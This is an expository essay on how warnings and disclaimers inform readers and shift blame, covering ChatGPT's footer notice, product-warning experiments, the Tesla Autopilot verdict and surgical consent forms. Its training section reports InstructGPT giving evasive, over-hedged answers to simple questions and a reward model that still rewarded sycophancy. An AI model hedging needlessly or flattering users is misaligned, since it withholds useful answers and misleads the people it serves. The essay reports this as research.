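# Disclaimers and warnings as devices that shift blame away from the speaker

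## What a warning does for the reader and for the speaker

A warning is a statement that something may cause harm. A disclaimer limits what the speaker vouches for or takes responsibility for. Manufacturers print warnings on tools and medicine boxes, hospitals put them in consent forms, and companies write disclaimers into contracts. AI companies now attach both to chatbot answers. Both can help readers avoid harm, and both can reduce the blame on the speaker if harm occurs anyway.

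OpenAI displays this notice beneath conversations in its chatbot ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." (quoted in full in Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025, *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*). The notice is a blanket disclaimer, because the same text accompanies every answer, whether the user has asked for a poem or a drug dose. A specific caveat concerns a particular risk in the answer at hand. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot what to take for back pain, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen but adds that nobody on the blood thinner warfarin should take it, because the two together can cause serious bleeding. Both the notice and the warning about warfarin are caveats, a word that covers any warning, disclaimer or expression of doubt in an AI answer or attached to it.

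A warning's informing effect is the change in what readers know or do. For example, a user on warfarin who reads a specific caveat about ibuprofen learns of a danger and can choose another painkiller. The protective effect is the reduction in blame or liability for the speaker, which in practice means the company when the speaker is a chatbot. If the user takes ibuprofen anyway and ends up in hospital, her friends or a jury may blame her partly because she had read the caveat, and they may blame the company less.

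A caveat can both inform the reader and protect the speaker from blame, but it can also do one without the other. After an accident, a company can point to a footer that the user never read. If an observer accepts that defence, the footer protects the company without having informed anyone. If a company instead announced that its chatbot often gets children's doses wrong by a factor of ten, parents would learn something useful, but many people would blame the company more for offering dosing advice that it knew to be bad. A disclaimer deep in the terms of service neither informs nor protects if no user opens it and no judge gives it weight.

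How much a caveat can inform readers depends first on its content. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions, invented quotations and citations, and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions, and recommends that users verify quotations, data and technical information. ChatGPT's footer includes none of this detail. In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison made a similar complaint about an earlier wording, which warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information". He thought this was a massive understatement. In his example, ChatGPT insisted that a court case existed and that two legal databases held it, although it had no access to either. Willison proposed adding short tips inside the conversation while keeping the sentence below it.

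Maitra and colleagues object to the notice on other grounds, arguing that it shifts the work of checking onto users while the system keeps answering in a confident and persuasive tone. This argument is about what OpenAI asks of its users. It includes no data on whom people blame after a bad answer, so that question needs separate evidence.

### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsibility" is an awkward word for that question because it has several meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* separates accountability, meaning eligibility for praise or blame, from responsibility in the sense of a role or duty. Causal responsibility is a third meaning. The chatbot's recommendation, the user's decision to swallow the tablets and the doctor's prescription of warfarin all helped to cause the bleeding, but that alone doesn't mean anyone deserves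 blame for it. The psychology paper *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) leaves the term out of its theory because earlier researchers had used it for causality, obligation, intention and blame itself.

Liability is responsibility that a court enforces, and it can differ greatly from the blame that people feel. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how jurors divide fault for AI accidents, give the example of a victim who loses $100,000 and bears 1% of the fault. Under the American rule of comparative negligence, the victim can still recover $99,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing. Where the second rule applies, a warning that shifts even a small share of the blame onto the reader can free the speaker from paying anything. The chatbot cannot be a defendant because the law does not treat it as a person.

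When an accident leads to a dispute over a warning, the user and the producer each already have grounds for blaming the other, and both can be sincere. Fischhoff and Merz (1994), in *The Inconvenient Public*, observe that injured users thought they were acting sensibly, so the accident surprised them and they felt someone else should have supplied the expertise they lacked. Producers, in hindsight, remember the care they took and see no ambiguity in their own instructions.

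### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues' Path Model of Blame describes blame as the outcome of a series of questions, each depending on the answer to the one before. The observer first notices a norm violation, such as a patient bleeding internally after taking a common painkiller, and then asks whether a person or group caused it. If not, the observer may be sad or angry but has nobody to blame. If so, the observer asks whether that agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blames the agent little if they justify the act and heavily if they do not.

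Harm from products or advice is mostly unintentional, and in such cases observers ask whether the agent should have prevented it and whether the agent could have. An obligation to prevent harm can come from a role, a relationship or the situation; a pharmacist, unlike a passer-by, has one towards a customer. The capacity to prevent harm requires both the ability to foresee the event and the physical ability to stop it. According to the model, people blame an agent for an unintended harm only if they ascribe or assume both obligation and capacity. They do not have to consider every question separately, since one known fact can settle several.

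Some experimental evidence supports the order of the questions. Malle and colleagues report a study in which participants read about bad events and could ask for any information before deciding who or what was to blame. They asked about causes first, then about intention, and then, if the act was intentional, about reasons. If the event was unintentional, they often asked about prevention and also requested background information. There is less evidence on obligation, because most experiments use stories in which the agent obviously had one. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, replied that some of the cases they study may be exceptions to standard models of blame. This objection has some bearing on warnings, because the reader whom a warning exposes to blame is usually also the person who got hurt.

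Nguyen and colleagues applied the model to AI. They asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in stories about a kidnapping scam with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligation and capacity, and then divided the fault. The researchers compared pairs of parties who the participant thought had caused the harm unintentionally. The party with more of the two factors, obligation and capacity, received at least as much fault in 84.0% of pairs, compared with 57.6% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. When a participant gave the same answers for both parties, the two shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs. So the model predicts well which party gets more of the blame, but it is much less accurate about how much each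 gets. The experiment did not vary warnings, so what follows about them is inferred from the model.

### What changes when the reader has had a warning

If the user on warfarin gets no caveat and takes a common painkiller, she helps to cause her own bleeding, but she cannot foresee it because she has no reason to suspect the drug. On the Path Model, observers should not blame her.

With the specific caveat, she knows of the danger and has the capacity to prevent the harm by taking something else. She may also acquire an obligation, since Malle and colleagues note that knowing of a risk can create a duty to take special care. A clear instruction also makes it easy for observers to picture what she should have done. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment by Creyer and Gürhan in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the option of putting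 on seat belts.

OpenAI's notice fits the model less well. A request to check important information can create an obligation, but it adds little capacity, because it doesn't indicate which sentence is wrong or what the danger would be. A user who has never heard that painkillers interact with blood thinners has no reason to single out the ibuprofen for checking. Applied strictly, the model predicts that a blanket disclaimer protects the speaker from blame less than a specific caveat does. But observers may not apply it strictly, because someone who hears of the accident afterwards knows which fact the user should have looked up and might accept "OpenAI told her to check" as a complete answer.

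After giving a warning, the speaker still has an obligation and the capacity to prevent harm. The recommendation still contributed to the harm, and the caveat is evidence of foresight, since a company whose chatbot mentions the interaction can hardly claim that nobody could have known about it. The extent of the company's obligation is still open to argument, and a clear warning may have been all that anyone could reasonably ask. But if the user had typed that she takes warfarin, an observer could expect the chatbot not to recommend ibuprofen at all, even with a caveat.

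An older experiment by Fincham and Shultz, which Malle and colleagues reanalyse, shows how much foresight can matter when a second person does the damage. In the story, a prankster hides someone's ring in a shampoo bottle. When the ring slipped from the prankster's own hand and went down the drain, participants rated her blame at 7.9 on a scale from 1 to 9. When another person used the shampoo and flushed the ring away, the rating was 5.6 if the prankster could not have foreseen how it happened and 7.2 if she could have foreseen that somebody might do so by accident. The prankster gave no warning, so the result is only a partial parallel. But a company that publishes a notice about mistakes has foreseen that some users will act on one by accident, and participants blamed the prankster who could have foreseen such an accident nearly as much as the one who lost the ring herself.

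### How researchers measure the two effects

The simplest test of whether a warning informs readers is whether they understand the risk. Fischhoff and Merz divide this understanding into quantitative, which is knowing how large the risk is, and qualitative, which is knowing how it arises and how to control it. The warfarin caveat provides qualitative but not quantitative understanding. OpenAI's notice provides very little of either, because it includes no error rate and no explanation of when errors occur.

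Readers can understand a warning without changing their behaviour, and researchers also distinguish behaviour from attitude. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice; in chatbot studies, reliance usually means acting on an answer without checking it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) asked people to rate advisory paragraphs that came with AI disclaimers. Average trust was 3.94 on a five-point scale, and participants rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25. These ratings record attitudes and self-reports, and a person who reports some influence may still follow the advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts earlier studies by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance, and includes one on the ChatGPT notice with medical students working on diagnoses. Lower reliance is not in itself a success,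 because a warning can also reduce reliance by leading people to reject correct answers.

Researchers usually measure how well a warning protects the speaker from blame by asking participants to divide 100% of the responsibility for a harm among the parties. Psychologists who study product labels have used this task, called responsibility allocation, to see whether a warning lowers the manufacturer's share. Because the shares must total 100%, raising the reader's share lowers someone else's, even if the participant blames that party as much as before. Separate blame ratings for each party avoid this problem. Verdicts from mock jurors or real courts come closest to measuring liability, but a court also has to decide whether the defendant owed a duty and whether a breach of it caused the damage.

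Any study of whether a warning shifts blame onto users needs a comparison group that saw no warning, because people blame users even without one. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 36% of participants first assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 cases where the AI had received a share, the victim's or the user's percentage rose noticeably. Part of that rise is arithmetic, since the remaining shares have to grow to fill 100%. After the researchers allowed for proportional growth, the shift remained in 26 of 95 cases.

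### How an assistant could learn to add caveats

OpenAI wrote the footer notice by hand, but the model produces a caveat like the one about warfarin as it answers, and the company influences that caveat only indirectly, through training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step training procedure used at OpenAI. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters, people whom a company pays or asks to score or compare AI answers. First, the raters wrote example answers, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the raters ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers by predicting which ones raters prefer. Finally, the assistant produced new answers, the reward model scored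 them, and training adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. Through the reward model, the assistant can learn to produce whatever raters tend to favour, for good reasons or bad.

Ouyang and colleagues' model, InstructGPT, sometimes gave evasive answers to simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that raters therefore tended to reward hedged answers, and that the reward model picked up this preference. They did not test this explanation or count how often the model gave evasive answers.

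Later work gives some support to the second half of that explanation. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs of answers in which the preferred one contained more hedging words. The correlation between the model's preferences and the amount of hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The model became sensitive to hedging even though hedging was only a side feature of the data set, whose preferred answers were also longer.

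A language model can now act as a judge, scoring answers in place of a human rater. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that standard training can magnify small quirks in preference data. Companies also write principles for their assistants, such as the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI used classifiers built on GPT-4 to detect when the model's own answers broke human-written rules. If the principles favour caution, a judge that applies them may prefer answers with caveats. A similar case suggests that a principle against needless caveats would not reliably remove them. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model was fitted to choices that the language model Gemma had made under Claude's constitution. It still rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution explicitly discourages.

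Preference ratings could also discourage caveats. Human raters and a reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) penalised expressions of doubt, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes this bias as common in reward models. The effect may depend on the subject of the question and the type of caveat. *UNMASK* (2026) found that apologetic refusals were a near-perfect marker of the preferred answer in the safety portion of one set of preference comparisons.

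A rater scores the text of a caveat without seeing its effect on the reader. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters could not see the situation in which someone would read an answer. If an answer about back pain includes a warning about warfarin, a rater can check that the warning is true and relevant, but cannot know whether the person with back pain takes warfarin or reads that far.

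## Product warnings: four experiments on who is held responsible

*Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation* (Laughery, Laughery and colleagues, 1998) reports four experiments in which American psychology students read short accounts of accidents with consumer products. After each account, the students divided 100% of the responsibility among the manufacturer, the retailer and the consumer. The researchers expected a warning to shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the consumer and wanted to know by how much, partly because juries in American product cases often have to weigh a warning when they divide responsibility for an injury.

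The table gives the average shares of responsibility. A "good" warning had colour, a picture and explicit detail, while a "poor" one was a plain paragraph. Retailers received about 7% or less on average, so nearly all the shifts in responsibility were between the other two parties.

| Experiment | Students | What participants read | Consumer's share | Manufacturer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | Warning | 94% | 4% |
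| | | No warning | 68% | 31% |
| 2 | 71 | Good warning | 79% | 15% |
| | | Poor warning | 76% | 20% |
| | | No warning | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 38 | Good warning, next to the poor one | 83% | 11% |
| | | Poor warning, next to the good one | 69% | 25% |
| 4 | 88 | Warning | 85% | 11% |
| | | No warning | 41% | 49% |

Four times in their text, Laughery and colleagues write that manufacturers received more responsibility than consumers overall. Their tables show the opposite, so this is almost certainly a slip.

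### The ibuprofen story

The 29 participants in experiment 1 were all students at Rice University in Texas. Each read eight accident stories. One group read all eight with a warning, and the other read all eight without one.

In one story, Janet Williams is eight and a half months pregnant and has toothache from a cracked filling. She puts off the dental work until after the birth, buys a bottle of ibuprofen and takes the tablets for three days. The toothache goes away, but four days later she gives birth early to a baby with severe brain damage, which doctors trace to the drug. One version ends with the label's instruction not to use ibuprofen in the third trimester and its warning that severe damage to the unborn child may result. The other version leaves the label out.

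Janet did the same things in both versions. Participants who read about the label gave her 91% of the responsibility and the manufacturer 3%, while those who did not read about it gave her 51% and the manufacturer 46%.

This fits the Path Model of Blame, since the label allowed her to foresee and prevent the harm. But nothing in the story indicates that she read the label. Participants may have assumed that she did, or they may have thought that a pregnant woman ought to check. Either way, the warning protected the manufacturer almost completely, even though participants had no evidence that it had informed her. They also can't have reasoned simply that the victim had accepted a known risk, because the victim was the baby.

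Averaged over the eight products, the warning raised the consumer's share from 68% to 94%. Each group had only about 15 people, so the figures for single products are rough, but an average difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .0001). The consumer's share rose most for fertilizer, by 49 percentage points, followed by suntan lotion at 44 and ibuprofen at 40. It rose by only 5 points for an ax, because participants gave the consumer 93% even without a warning. Laughery and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on how obvious the danger was. Most people know that an ax can injure a foot, but few would guess that a common painkiller can harm a fetus.

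### Good and poor warnings

For experiment 2 the researchers recruited 71 students from Rice and the University of Houston. They chose eight new products and avoided any whose danger was obvious. This time three groups read the same stories, one with good warnings, one with poor warnings and one with none.

In one story, John Brent sets up a trampoline for a family reunion, tries some somersaults and breaks his neck. The poor warning was a plain paragraph that mentioned severe injuries from improper use and included an instruction not to attempt flips or somersaults. In the good version, the researchers added a picture and colour, described the hazard and its consequences explicitly, and followed the layout of an American national standard for safety signs. Participants gave John 87% of the responsibility with either version and 57% with no warning.

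The averages for all eight products were similar: 79% for the consumer with a good warning, 76% with a poor one and 41% with none. The difference between good and poor warnings was not statistically significant. Laughery and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because earlier research had linked design features such as colour and explicit wording to whether people notice, read, understand and heed a warning. They attribute the result to each participant having seen only one kind of warning. With no other kind for comparison, participants probably noted that a warning was present and didn't consider how good it was.

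To test this, the researchers ran experiment 3, in which 38 new students read the same eight stories, each followed by both warnings. After examining both, the students divided the responsibility twice, once as if the product had carried the good warning and once as if it had carried the poor one. This time the consumer's average share was 83% with the good warning and 69% with the poor one, while the manufacturer's was 11% and 25%. The gap was widest for an infant cradle, with the consumer's share at 74% with the good warning and 50% with the poor one.

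Laughery and colleagues were not sure that this second result was genuine. Students who see two versions of a label side by side can easily guess that the researchers expect them to treat the versions differently, and may do so for that reason. Psychologists call such a cue a demand characteristic. The researchers reply that the differences between the labels are known to affect real users, so participants had good reason to consider them. This is a fair defence of the participants' judgement, but Experiment 2 suggests that they would not have made the distinction without such a strong hint.

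Both situations have counterparts outside the laboratory. A neighbour who hears about John's accident knows of one label at most. A juror also starts with one label, but the injured person's lawyer can call an expert to present a better one, which brings the juror closer to experiment 3. So a weak warning may protect a company quite well in casual conversation but less well in a trial, though Laughery and colleagues did not test this with jurors. AI raters who compare two answers side by side are also closer to experiment 3.

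Even the poor warnings in these experiments were specific. The trampoline warning mentioned somersaults, and the diving board warning mentioned deep dives, which is how the woman in that story broke her neck. We therefore can't infer from the 76% figure how people would judge a blanket disclaimer. A sticker reading "Trampolines can cause injuries. Jump carefully." would be the closest equivalent to ChatGPT's footer, but none of the four experiments included a condition designed to test a notice that general.

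The comparison group also changed. In experiment 1, the version without a warning didn't mention labels. In experiment 2, the researchers replaced the warning with a sentence saying that the product contained no warning information, which may have drawn attention to something the manufacturer had failed to do. This could be one reason why the consumer's share without a warning was 41% in experiment 2 and 68% in experiment 1. Another could be that the dangers in experiment 2 were less obvious. Either would make the warning's protective effect look larger in experiment 2.

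### Obvious dangers and severe injuries

In experiment 4, 88 students read about ten products. The researchers varied both whether there was a warning and how badly the user was hurt. The students also rated how obvious each danger was, from 0 to 8. They gave the lowest rating, 2.3, to the cold medicine NyQuil and the highest, 5.4, to the ax.

Without a warning, the more obvious the danger, the more responsible people held the consumer (a correlation of 0.58). With a warning, the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers attribute the fall to a ceiling effect, since a warning had already raised the consumer's average share of responsibility to 85% and obviousness could add little. Warnings made more difference for the five products with chemical hazards, such as medicines and pesticide, than for the five with mechanical hazards.

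If the same holds for AI answers, a caveat should protect the company most when users are least able to spot the danger themselves, as with a drug interaction. But this is an inference from results for fertilizer and cold medicine, and the four experiments provide no direct evidence for it.

The severity of the injury mattered much less. In the severe version of the saw story, the user lost the use of his dominant hand, and in the mild version he cut it. Across all products, participants assigned consumers 61% of the responsibility for severe injuries and 65% for mild ones, and assigned manufacturers 32% and 28%. For at least one product, participants saw the two versions as almost equally severe. They rated a gas-grill fire that destroyed a house at 5.3 for severity, and one that caused $500 of damage at 5.2.

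Severity had a weak effect except when the product had a warning. Participants then held manufacturers more responsible for severe injuries than for mild ones in virtually all the stories. Laughery and colleagues suggest that sympathy for the victim may explain this. They also suggest that when a product could maim somebody, people expect the manufacturer to consider a safer design as well as warn. They did not ask participants about this, but American law includes a rule to the same effect.

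### Why a warning shifts responsibility

Laughery and colleagues offer several explanations for the shift. People may see the warning as part of the product, so a product without one seems unsafe in itself. They may think that consumers have a right to the information they need to make a decision, and that consumers who receive it should use it. Hindsight may also play a part, because a danger looks more obvious to someone who knows the outcome. People may also prefer to believe that they would have been more careful than the victim, which makes the accident less frightening. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

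The last two would apply even when there is no warning. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants saw product names but did not read about an accident. They assigned 30% of the responsibility for safety to users, 50% to manufacturers and 20% to retailers. In the 1998 stories without a warning, consumers received 41% or 68%. The comparison is loose because the products differed, but the higher figures are what one would expect if reading about a particular person's accident leads people to hold that person more responsible.

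A company's advertising can conflict with its labels. Griffin, Babin and Darden (1992), in *Consumer Assessments of Responsibility for Product-Related Injuries*, varied promotional policies, warning labels and regulations in a story about an injury. How companies handled these could affect whom consumers held responsible, and so could how unexpected the injury was. Their experiment, which predates that of Laughery and colleagues, included promotion as a factor. The ibuprofen story leaves this out, since Janet did not see an advertisement that described the tablets as safe for everyone.

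Experiments 1, 2 and 4 found the same main result, which is reassuring because the samples were small. But the same team ran them all, using the same task and students whose average age was 20 or 21. The participants read a page or two of text, heard no lawyers and discussed their answers with no one. Because the shares had to total 100%, some of the drop in the manufacturer's share followed automatically from assigning more responsibility to others. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the exact percentages would probably not carry over to older people, other products or the present day.

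### What users do with warnings

The four experiments cannot show whether the labels would have prevented an accident, because nobody used a product in any of them. In *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information*, Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988) studied the link between hazard warnings and precautions in a field experiment with 957 consumers. They asked consumers to recall in their own words what they knew about a product's use and risks.

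Laughery and colleagues write that people are more likely to notice, read, understand and heed a warning that has colour and a picture and that explicitly states the hazard, the consequences and the instructions. They base this on earlier reviews of research on warnings, by DeJoy in 1989 and by two members of their own team in 1997.

Together with experiment 2, this suggests that a manufacturer could save money by replacing a good label with a plain paragraph, keep most of its protection from blame and leave its customers worse off. More users would overlook the danger, but observers who saw only the new label would give the injured user almost as much of the responsibility as before, 76% rather than 79%. However, the evidence on users' behaviour and the evidence on observers' blame come from different studies. Laughery and colleagues did not measure both for the same labels, which would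 be the proper test.

### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

American product law limits how far a company can rely on a label. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* summarizes legal principles and is not binding, but judges often follow it. Section 2 divides defects into manufacturing faults, design faults, and inadequate instructions or warnings. A design is defective if the company could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

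According to the commentary on section 2, a company that can reasonably remove a risk by changing a product's design should do so rather than rely on a warning that would leave a significant part of the risk in place. For example, a company might sell a table saw without a blade guard and attach a label telling users to keep their fingers clear of the blade. If a guard would be cheap and would not get in the way of the work, the label does not make the saw reasonably safe. The rule exists because some users will never see a warning and others will be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it, while a guard protects all of them.

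Courts in Florida apply a test worded almost the same as this rule, and also ask whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under either approach, a manufacturer is not liable merely because a safer design was possible.

Participants in the laboratory had little opportunity to think along these lines, because the ibuprofen, trampoline and diving-board stories include no safer design that the manufacturer could have chosen. The label was the only thing the manufacturer might have done differently in these stories, so it is less surprising that the label mattered so much.

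### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2025 a federal jury in Florida had to consider both warnings and design. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers within the lane and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it. Its cruise control limits the speed to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. It went straight through a T-junction into the Tahoe, which hit two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon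 Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

Tesla had given drivers many warnings. In the owner's manual, it restricted Autosteer, the steering feature, to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, and warned that ignoring this could cause injury or death. It also cautioned that the cruise control might not brake for some stationary vehicles, especially above 50 miles per hour. Before first using Autosteer, drivers had to enable it on the touchscreen, where they saw an instruction to do so only if they were willing to pay close attention. Each time they engaged it, they saw a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

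McGee never read the manual, which was available on the touchscreen. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that driving safely was his responsibility. But he also thought of Autopilot as a copilot and mistakenly expected it to stop for a parked car.

His record also shows that repeated alerts can have little effect on a particular driver. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, after which he would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and continue using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature. This is one driver's record, and the alerts may have worked well for others.

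Before the trial, Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that it had no duty to warn anybody about driving without watching the road because the danger is obvious. Florida law excuses companies from warning about obvious dangers, much as the students gave the user of an unlabelled ax 93% of the responsibility. But the court thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and it was not convinced that this danger would be obvious to an ordinary consumer. It noted that the name "Autopilot" might mislead people, that a significant number of consumers in Tesla's own surveys believed a car with Autopilot could drive itself, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had called cars with the system safer than human drivers. Griffin and colleagues had found that this kind of promotion could matter.

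The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida then found that the on-screen messages were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they did not mention what could happen to a driver who ignored them. The warnings in the manual appeared clear, but McGee had not read them. In Florida this usually defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, on the reasoning that better wording would not have helped someone who never looked at it. As in the ibuprofen story, a manufacturer can then benefit from a warning that did not reach the user. An exception applies if the manufacturer is at fault for the user's failure to read the warning, for instance because it was badly placed. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so the court left this question to the jury.

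However, an unread warning does not rebut a claim about design. Tesla told drivers in the manual not to use Autosteer on city streets or where pedestrians might be present, yet it let them engage Autopilot on two-lane county roads like the one in Key Largo. The plaintiffs argued that the software should have prevented this. They also criticised the automatic braking and the system that monitored drivers' attention. In effect, they claimed that Tesla had relied on a warning in the manual when it could have built in a technical restriction.

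In a motion filed after the trial, Tesla (2025) replied that no car in the world in 2019 had all the features the plaintiffs' experts wanted, and that the best cars of that year could not have avoided the crash in Tesla's own tests. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that liability in such cases would therefore discourage companies from introducing new ones. Tesla counted one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds before impact. Their timing looks less favourable to Tesla in the court's earlier summary. About 66 seconds before the crash, McGee received an alert that the cruise control would not brake, then nothing more until Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision.

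The jury returned its verdict on 1 August 2025. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and awarded $243 million against Tesla, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) reports. By Tesla's calculation, $42.3 million of this was its share of the compensation and $200 million was punitive damages.

As in the experiments, the driver who had received warnings got the larger share. But Tesla's 33% is higher than the manufacturer's average share in any experimental condition with a warning (4% to 25%), and close to the 31% that manufacturers received in experiment 1 with no warning. Several differences could explain this. The jurors had heard detailed evidence about alternative designs and Tesla's publicity, and the plaintiffs had attacked the warnings as hard to find. The students had a warning printed in front of them and no reason to doubt that Janet could have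 read it.

We cannot tell from the verdict which of these reasons mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes it as a sign that the jurors accepted the plaintiffs' main theories about the design, which were that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads and made sure that drivers paid attention. Tesla, seeking a new trial, argued that there was no evidence of which theory the jury had accepted. No other jury heard the same case without the warnings, so nobody knows whether the warnings lowered Tesla's share of the blame. The case is also unusual because courts had dismissed many similar claims against Tesla or the company had settled them before trial, and here it had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

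Liability depended heavily on who was suing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had received no warning from Tesla and bore none of the fault. Marquette University Law School points out that if McGee had sued for his own injuries, the same split of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, which bar claims by anyone who bears more than half the fault. Under that rule, a small shift in blame matters most when the plaintiff's share is near 50%, and in the ibuprofen story Janet's share was 51% even without the warning.

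Tesla's motion also relied on another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court had ruled out punitive damages earlier in 2025 and observed that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. Tesla argued that the same reasoning should apply to McGee's crash, but the trial judge let the verdict stand, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs responded that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

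## Medical consent forms: what they tell patients and how jurors read them

Unlike Janet in the ibuprofen story, a surgical patient usually signs a form listing the risks of her operation, which is evidence that someone at least showed her the warning. If one of those risks then harms her, people may feel she accepted it. So the form can protect a surgeon much as a label protects a manufacturer, and courts have had to decide when jurors may hear about it.

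### Accepting a risk and accepting careless treatment

Informed consent is a patient's agreement to treatment after learning what it involves. In Pennsylvania, a surgeon must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's situation would consider significant when deciding whether to have the operation. The state's Supreme Court restated this duty in *Brady v. Urbas* (2015, text on FindLaw).

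If a surgeon leaves out such a risk, the patient can sue for lack of informed consent. Pennsylvania treats this as battery, which means touching people without their permission, because a patient under anaesthetic usually cannot object. Other states treat it as a kind of negligence. Pope (2018), in *Reading Packet for Week 6*, teaches law students that lack of informed consent is a type of medical malpractice, separate from battery.

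To win a separate claim about the treatment itself, the patient must prove that the treatment fell below the standard of care, the practice the profession generally accepts, and that this caused the injury. A consent form does not lower that standard. A patient who signs a form listing nerve damage accepts the risk that it will happen even if the surgeon does everything right, but she does not agree to let the surgeon skip the scan that would have shown where the nerve was.

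The Path Model of Blame leads to the same conclusion. A surgical patient who has read the form can foresee nerve damage, but she can prevent it only by refusing the operation. Once she is unconscious, only the surgical team can prevent harm.

In *Brady*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania added that patients know far less about medicine than doctors do, which makes any supposed consent to negligence suspect. It left open one possible exception, for treatments that are experimental or outside the medical mainstream. Such treatments may have no settled standard of care, and some courts have considered letting the doctor argue that the patient took on the specific risks she had agreed to.

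### Brady v. Urbas

Maria Brady had a hammer toe on her right foot, a deformity in which the middle of the toe rises and rubs against the shoe. Between March 2008 and January 2010 her podiatrist, William Urbas, operated on it four times. Before each operation he explained the risks, and she signed a form acknowledging them. The toe ended up extremely short and constantly painful, according to the Pennsylvania Superior Court's earlier appeal decision, *Brady v. Urbas* (2013). Another podiatrist later restored most of its length with a bone graft.

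Brady sued Urbas for negligence in the last three operations. She did not claim that he had failed to warn her, and she asked the trial judge to exclude the consent forms, but the judge allowed them. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Urbas's lawyers questioned Brady at length about her signatures. In closing, they argued that he was not negligent because he had listed a particular risk on one of the forms and talked to her about it. Brady and her lawyer repeatedly told the jury that she had never signed a form listing "negligent surgery" as a risk. During deliberations, the jurors nevertheless asked for the forms because they needed to know what she had agreed to. Shortly after receiving them, they found that Urbas had not been negligent.

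The Superior Court ordered a new trial and held that evidence of informed consent is irrelevant in a malpractice case. It borrowed its reasoning from a 2004 Virginia decision, in which judges feared that a jury would mistake consent to surgery for consent to the injury and treat the form as a waiver.

The state's Supreme Court agreed that Brady should have a new trial, but it narrowed the rule. A patient's agreement does not make it more or less likely that the surgeon chose the wrong operation or performed it badly, so jurors should generally not hear about that agreement when negligence is the only claim. A list of risks may still be relevant, because it can help establish what competent care involves. The defence may also use a consent form to contradict a patient who testifies that she never consented to a risk.

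The jurors' request suggests, but does not prove, that they read the forms as a waiver. Experts on both sides testified that Brady's complications after the first operation were common, but they disagreed about whether Urbas was negligent. The jury may simply have believed his expert. The Supreme Court said only that there was a substantial possibility that the verdict rested on an improper consideration.

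### Mitchell v. Shikora

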